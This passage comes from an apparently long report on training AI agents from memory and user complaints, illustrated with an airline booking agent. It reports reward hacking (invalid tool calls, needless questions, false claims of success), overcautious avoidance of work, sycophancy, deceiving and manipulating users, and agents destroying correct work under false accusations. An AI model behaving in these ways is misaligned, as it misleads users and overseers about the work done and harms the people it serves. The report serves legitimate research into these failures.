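On PlanCraft and ScienceWorld, lessons from failed runs were more useful than lessons from successful ones, and using both worked best. This seems to conflict with Ji and colleagues' result, where removing failure lessons helped. The two studies used different models and different ways of writing lessons, and either difference could explain the conflict. Lessons from failures were also riskier. When memory contained only failure lessons, the agent failed 9.3% of the tasks it usually solved on PlanCraft and 9.4% on ScienceWorld. The links lowered these rates to 7.1% and 8.9%.

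A linked lesson can still be wrong, because the diagnosis behind it may be wrong. Checking also raised the cost per task by 17%.

### Lessons from recoveries and slow successes

Researchers at IBM also draw lessons from attempts that succeeded after a mistake or took longer than necessary. In Fang, Isahagian and colleagues' *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026), a model traces each result back to the decisions behind it and writes three kinds of tip:

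- **Strategy tips** come from clean successes, such as checking that a payment method exists before starting a checkout.
- **Recovery tips** come from mistakes the agent fixed. An attempt in which it swapped two airports, noticed and went on to change the booking could provide one.
- **Optimization tips** come from inefficient successes, such as removing items from a shopping cart one by one when a single call would empty it.

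The researchers tested the tips with GPT-4.1 on new AppWorld tasks. AppWorld groups related tasks into scenarios, and an agent completes a scenario only if it succeeds at every task in it. Scenario completion rose from 50.0% to 64.3%. On the hardest scenarios it rose from 19.1% to 47.6%, which matches an increase from 4 to 10 out of 21 scenarios.

Success on individual tasks rose much less, from 69.6% to 73.2%, or about six tasks out of 168. So most of the gain in scenarios came from the remaining failures falling in fewer scenarios. The tips may have made the agent more consistent, but some of this could be luck. The paper gives no margins of error and doesn't test the three kinds of tip separately.

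Choosing the right tips mattered. When the software took tips only from the three most similar past tasks, the agent completed 48.2% of scenarios, slightly fewer than the agent without memory.

### Memory or training?

Memory and training have different strengths:

| | Memory | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A rule can take effect in the next conversation | The developer has to train and test a new version |
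| Undoing a mistake | Delete the rule and check any lessons from runs that used it | Return to an earlier version or train again |
| Auditing | Staff can read the rule and the record behind it | Staff can inspect the training data, but it is hard to trace a decision to one example |
| Reach | Works only when the software retrieves the rule and the agent follows it | Can affect any conversation, including ones where the change does harm |

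Memory suits rare, serious failures because one example is enough to write a rule. Fang and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning needs a lot of data, which may not exist for such failures. An airline with only ten lost bookings could write a rule about them the same day, without weighting those ten conversations heavily in training.

But an agent may understand a written rule and still not follow it. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Procedural Memory*, try to avoid this by storing no text. They record how a model's internal activity differs between good and bad attempts, or between good and bad steps in one failed attempt, and add that difference to the model's activity while it works on a similar task. This raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score on four benchmarks from 30.6 to 36.3. Written workflows did slightly better, at 37.9, and the two together reached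 41.9. Using the stored differences doesn't require retraining either, but an airline's staff couldn't read them as they would a written rule.

None of these studies compared memory with training on the same failures. A developer can use both, starting with a written rule as a quick fix until there are enough varied examples to train on.

### What a flag or severity rating could decide

Expert flags and severity ratings could help a developer decide which lessons to store and when to show them. Only parts of this proposal have any experimental support.

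The closest test is in *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers simulated an expert who graded an agent's attempts at ten early tasks, and used the graded attempts to start ACE's playbook. This improved ACE enough to match their own system, which used the same ten grades to adjust its automatic judges. The simulated expert gave only a pass or fail, taken from the benchmark, so the experiment doesn't show whether explaining the grades or marking critical steps would help. In the researchers' own system, it made no clear difference whether the stored lessons covered what to do, what to avoid or both.

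A full expert flag could supply the diagnosis and the correct action, so that no model has to guess them. If the expert's confidence was low, the lesson could wait for a second opinion. The severity rating could help decide when to show it. Showing a lesson is worthwhile under much the same condition as asking for confirmation, with one more factor:

p · q · H > a

where p is still the chance of a mistake and H its harm, q is the chance that the lesson prevents it, and a is now the cost of distracting the agent.

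Suppose a lost booking has a harm of 100, the lesson prevents half of such mistakes, and the distraction of showing it has a harm of 0.1 each time. If one conversation in 1,000 would end in a lost booking, showing the lesson in every conversation prevents an expected harm of 0.05 per conversation, which is less than the harm from distraction. If one in 20 calls to `cancel_reservation` is a mistake, showing the lesson just before each call prevents an expected harm of 2.5 per call. For a misquoted fee with a harm of 2, a lesson shown at the same odds would prevent an expected harm of only 0.05.

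Fang and colleagues already give each tip a priority based partly on how severe the outcome was, but they don't test whether this helps.

Severity could also protect useful lessons from automatic deletion. Asgari and colleagues count how often each lesson precedes a success or a failure, and their system can remove those with poor records. A lesson about lost bookings might get a poor record because it comes up mainly in difficult conversations, even if it prevents harm. An airline could require a specialist's approval before deleting any lesson from its worst failures.

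## What might an agent learn to do to avoid complaints?

A developer who trains an agent on complaints wants fewer failures, but the training only pushes down the number of complaints. These are different because a failure has to pass through several stages before it costs the agent anything. For each task that a user brings, the chance of a penalty is roughly

P(penalty) = a · f · d · c

where a is the chance that the agent attempts the task, f the chance that the attempt fails, d the chance that the user notices, and c the chance that a user who notices complains. Suppose an airline's agent attempts all of 1,000 booking changes and fails at 200. If customers notice half of the failures and complain about half of those, the airline gets 50 complaints. Halving any of the four factors would cut that to 25, but only a lower f means that the agent got better at its job.

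| What the agent does | Factor that falls | With the customer who wants to fly home on 26 May |
|---|---|---|
| Does less | a | Transfers her to staff at once |
| Asks needless questions | a | Keeps asking about her plans until she gives up |
| Pleases the user | c | Loses her booking, then apologises and praises her patience |
| Hides the error | d | Loses her booking and tells her the change went through |

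An agent could learn any of this without intending to, because penalising one behaviour makes the alternatives more likely. Agents already report false successes without any training on complaints.

### Two loopholes in live training

Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions to it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the process. In each round, Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it. If the tests show no serious decline, Cursor releases the new version, as often as every five hours. Because the rounds are so short, the training data comes from the current model or one very close to it, which avoids the problems of penalising old mistakes.

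In an A/B test on live users, agent edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response times fell by 10.3%. The post gives no margins of error. A drop in any of the four factors could have reduced dissatisfied messages. The rise in lasting edits is better evidence of improvement, although an agent that attempted only easy edits would also do well on that measure.

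Composer also learned two ways to avoid penalties, one of which was to make invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so they never received a negative reward. Discarded examples can't earn a positive reward either, so the habit probably grew indirectly. Each penalty for a valid call that failed would have raised the probability of the alternatives, including invalid calls, and training never lowered the probability of invalid calls. Cursor fixed this by counting them as negative examples. An airline would create the same loophole if it dropped every conversation with a software error from its training data.

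The other exploit was to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Suppose an edit earns +1 if the user keeps it and −1 otherwise, while a question earns 0. An edit with probability p of being kept then earns 2p − 1 on average, so asking earns more whenever p is below 50%, even after ten questions. Cursor wants its agent to ask about ambiguous requests, but Jackson and colleagues explain that the reward never began to penalize questions, and the rate of edits fell steeply. They noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward, though they don't give the new formula.

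One possible fix would be to charge a small amount k for each question and to score an unfinished task as −1. A question is then worthwhile only if

2(p′ − p) > k

where p′ is the chance of success once the user has answered. With k = 0.2, the agent should ask a question that raises its chances from 40% to 90%, but not one that raises them to 45%. An airline would have to exempt the confirmations that its policy requires, or the charge would teach the agent to skip them.

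Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder for an agent with real users, because people trying to get work done will object, and each exploit then serves as a bug report. That is plausible for needless questions, which users can see, but users' objections offer little protection against an agent's false claim that a booking has changed.

### When is doing less an improvement?

Doing less can be the right thing to learn. Cursor's earlier Tab model suggests a developer's next edit as they type, and unwanted suggestions are a distraction. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate its reward with a simplified version: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion is worth

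0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should stay silent when p is below 25%.

The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and developers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, developers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before, assuming that the model had the same number of opportunities. If the old acceptance rate was 25%, rejected suggestions fell from 75 to about 54 for every 100 that the old model made. This is an improvement, because the model had mostly dropped suggestions that developers would have rejected.

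Silence costs a developer very little, because they can just keep typing. An airline customer still needs her flight changed. If a success is worth g, a failure costs h and leaving the customer without help costs s, the agent should act when

p > (h − s) / (g + h)

The threshold is 80% for a risky cancellation with g = 1, h = 9 and s = 1, and 25% for a baggage question with g = 1, h = 1 and s = 0.5. If the developer leaves out s, the thresholds rise to 90% and 50%, and the agent turns away customers it should have helped. An airline should therefore track correct changes per 1,000 requests as well as the success rate of the attempts.

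### Flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered ChatGPT's users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding flattery in check. In its first statement, excerpted in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

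User approval also misled OpenAI when it decided whether to release the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt the new version's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response. The testers hadn't specifically identified flattery, so this is only modest evidence that experts would catch problems that user ratings miss. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release over such concerns even when user tests look good.

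Earlier experiments had produced worse behaviour in simulation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small Llama model with KTO on ratings from simulated users. In one task, a user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Admitting the error tended to earn a bad rating. The trained agent instead claimed that the booking had succeeded, tried to talk the user out of the trip, or asked for more details as if nothing had happened.

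The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The agent stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer users away from making them, which is harder to detect. In another setting, where users discussed personal problems, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The agent learned to recognise these users and gave them that encouragement, while treating everyone else properly. Williams and colleagues designed the feedback to be exploitable, so these results show that such behaviour is possible but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

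Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on human preferences makes a model agree more with false beliefs. In the simplest case, every answer that agrees with the user earns the same reward, and every answer that corrects her earns a reward lower by Δ. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by

e^(βΔ)

where β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose a customer wrongly believes that her ticket is refundable, and the agent would agree with her 30% of the time. With βΔ = 1, that rises to 54%. If the agent started at 1%, it would rise only to 2.7%, so a model that is sure of the policy is fairly safe under moderate training. The proposed remedy is to subtract just enough reward from agreement to stop it from increasing.

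The newest follow-up, *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, November 2026), suggests that preferences are often not the main source of flattery. It tested three open models after each stage of training. On three benchmarks, models trained only to imitate example answers had flattery scores at least 92% as high as the same models had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. One model, Tülu 3, became more likely to echo users' opinions (from 84.8% to 92.0%) but less likely to abandon a correct answer under pressure (from 50.9% to 45.1%).

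This doesn't rule out live ratings as a cause, because these models learned from fixed datasets. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) found that the source of the judgements matters. It compared preferred and rejected answers in three datasets of human choices. The preferred answer was the more agreeable one slightly more often than the less agreeable one, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and the agreement was often justified. But when users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between models, made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin reached 23.4 points.

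Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that a user's profile can increase flattery without any training. Placing a matching profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models. An airline that shows customer profiles to its agent should measure flattery before and after training on complaints, or it might blame the training for flattery that the profiles caused.

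### What agents do when a complaint is false

An agent that gives in to an unfounded complaint can ruin correct work. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, September 2026) measured this with 365 tasks in which the agent either inherits correct work or completes it itself, and a message then falsely blames that work for a later problem. The workspace contains evidence supporting the work, but the agent can't access the facts that would settle the matter. The agent should leave the work unchanged and ask for the missing evidence.

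After each run, software replays a fixed set of events and counts how many now fail. In one task, the agent had correctly set up the certificate that a website needs for secure connections, and a manager blamed the certificate for an error. The software then tried 60 secure connections, which all work if the agent leaves the certificate in place and all fail if the agent removes it.

Across 14 models, the share of runs in which the agent damaged correct work ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.06% for MiniMax-M2.7. Knowing the evidence that the work was correct often didn't prevent the damage. Claude Opus 5 damaged correct work in 19.66% of runs, and in more than half of those it had first cited that evidence. GPT-5.6-Sol deleted the website's only certificate after recognising that there was no replacement.

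Mao and colleagues tested two safeguards on two of the models. A written rule requiring new, checkable evidence before the agent reversed verified work cut the share of damaging runs from 41.89% to 13.15%. A gate that blocked irreversible actions when the agent seemed to be accepting a false accusation cut it to 10.82%. But every accusation in the benchmark was false, so an agent that ignored all complaints would get a perfect score. The results don't show whether these safeguards would also stop agents from fixing real mistakes.

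The study tests how agents behave when someone accuses them during their work, but it doesn't test the effect of training on complaints. Such training could plausibly make the problem worse. Suppose a customer misreads her itinerary and complains about a correct booking, and the agent changes it and gets her thanks. A developer who relies on her messages for labels would mark the correct booking as a failure and the harmful change as a success. Checking the complaint against the booking database first would prevent this.

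### Waiting for the outcome

A customer who doesn't yet know the outcome can't give a reliable rating. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a shopping assistant on ratings from a simulated customer. The customer rated one version right after the conversation and the other only after learning whether the product met their needs.

The researchers then had 200 people use the assistants in a simulated shop. Those who bought something rated the assistant again after learning whether it met their requirements, and could return it:

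| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

This is strong evidence that immediate ratings can hide a large difference in quality, though it comes from one kind of task with older models. People who bought nothing scored zero for the value of their decision and learned nothing new. Talking customers out of acting can still be a safe option for an agent scored this way.

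For a booking change, the airline could wait until the day of travel and check whether the customer flew on the date she asked for. That would catch both the lost booking and a false claim that the flight had changed. It would also slow training, since the airline might not learn the outcome until weeks after the conversation. Cursor expects its feedback to become slower but clearer as its agents take on longer tasks.

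### Checking sessions without complaints

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. It marked 62,557 as failures, and in 79% of those the user gave no open sign that anything was wrong. Another 12% of the failures were plainly visible, and 9% were mixed.

The exact share of failures that are invisible is uncertain. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so had no chance to object in the chat. Among longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible. The labels also come from a model. Its agreement with GPT-5.4 was 94% when both read the same summary of warning signs, but 86% when they read the conversations themselves.

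Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the old prompts. Failure rates fell from 41.7% to below 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. But no user saw the new answers, so this part of the result is weak evidence of whether people would complain today.

Even at 50%, complaints would miss too many failures to show whether training had worked. The airline can find out by randomly checking conversations against its booking records before and after training. If complaints fell from 50 to 25 per 1,000 while the failure rate stayed at 20%, the agent would have learned to avoid complaints. Checking 500 conversations each time would be enough to distinguish an unchanged failure rate from a drop to 10%. The airline should also track how often the agent acts, asks questions and transfers customers, as Cursor did with edits.

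### Paying for an honest admission

If training penalizes an agent as much for admitting a failure as for hiding it, it gives the agent no incentive to stay honest. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a small model 20 times on an arithmetic puzzle, rewarding only correct solutions and changing only the random seed between runs. The final models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but admitted anywhere from 25.7% to 90.3% of their failures.

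Rewarding a model directly for admitting failure can make it do so more often. But Feng and colleagues found that this works only while the model still sometimes admits failure, because training can't reinforce something the model never does. Developers should therefore add the reward early. They can also penalise the model for drifting from its original version on failed attempts. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this cut false claims of success from 27% to 14% of failures, and the model solved slightly more puzzles. Smaller models lost some accuracy.

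The size of the reward matters too. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study rewards that pay for a statement nobody checks, such as "I don't know". If that pays b, a correct answer pays r and the model's attempts succeed with probability p, trying is worthwhile only when

p · r > b

Their model got about 70% of school mathematics problems right when it answered, so with r = 1, giving up would be the better choice whenever the reward for it exceeded 0.7. An airline agent that succeeds at a quarter of difficult booking changes would start giving up on them once that reward exceeded 0.25.

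The airline can avoid this by giving the same reward, b, for admitting failure after a real attempt. Assuming r = 1, the agent then expects p + (1 − p)b from trying, which is more than b whenever p > 0 and b < 1. With p = 0.25 and b = 0.2, trying and admitting any failure is worth 0.40, giving up at once is worth 0.20, and trying but hiding any failure is worth 0.25 if a hidden failure earns nothing. The airline also has to keep the penalty for harm, or the agent could cancel a customer's flights and earn a reward for admitting it.

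Rewarding a model too highly for finding faults can also produce false alarms. Bottman and Oblomkov trained two models to judge whether programs were correct, and gave them a high reward for proving that a program had a bug. At the highest reward setting, the models called about half of the correct programs buggy. An airline should therefore reward an agent for admitting failure only when the airline's records show that the attempt failed.
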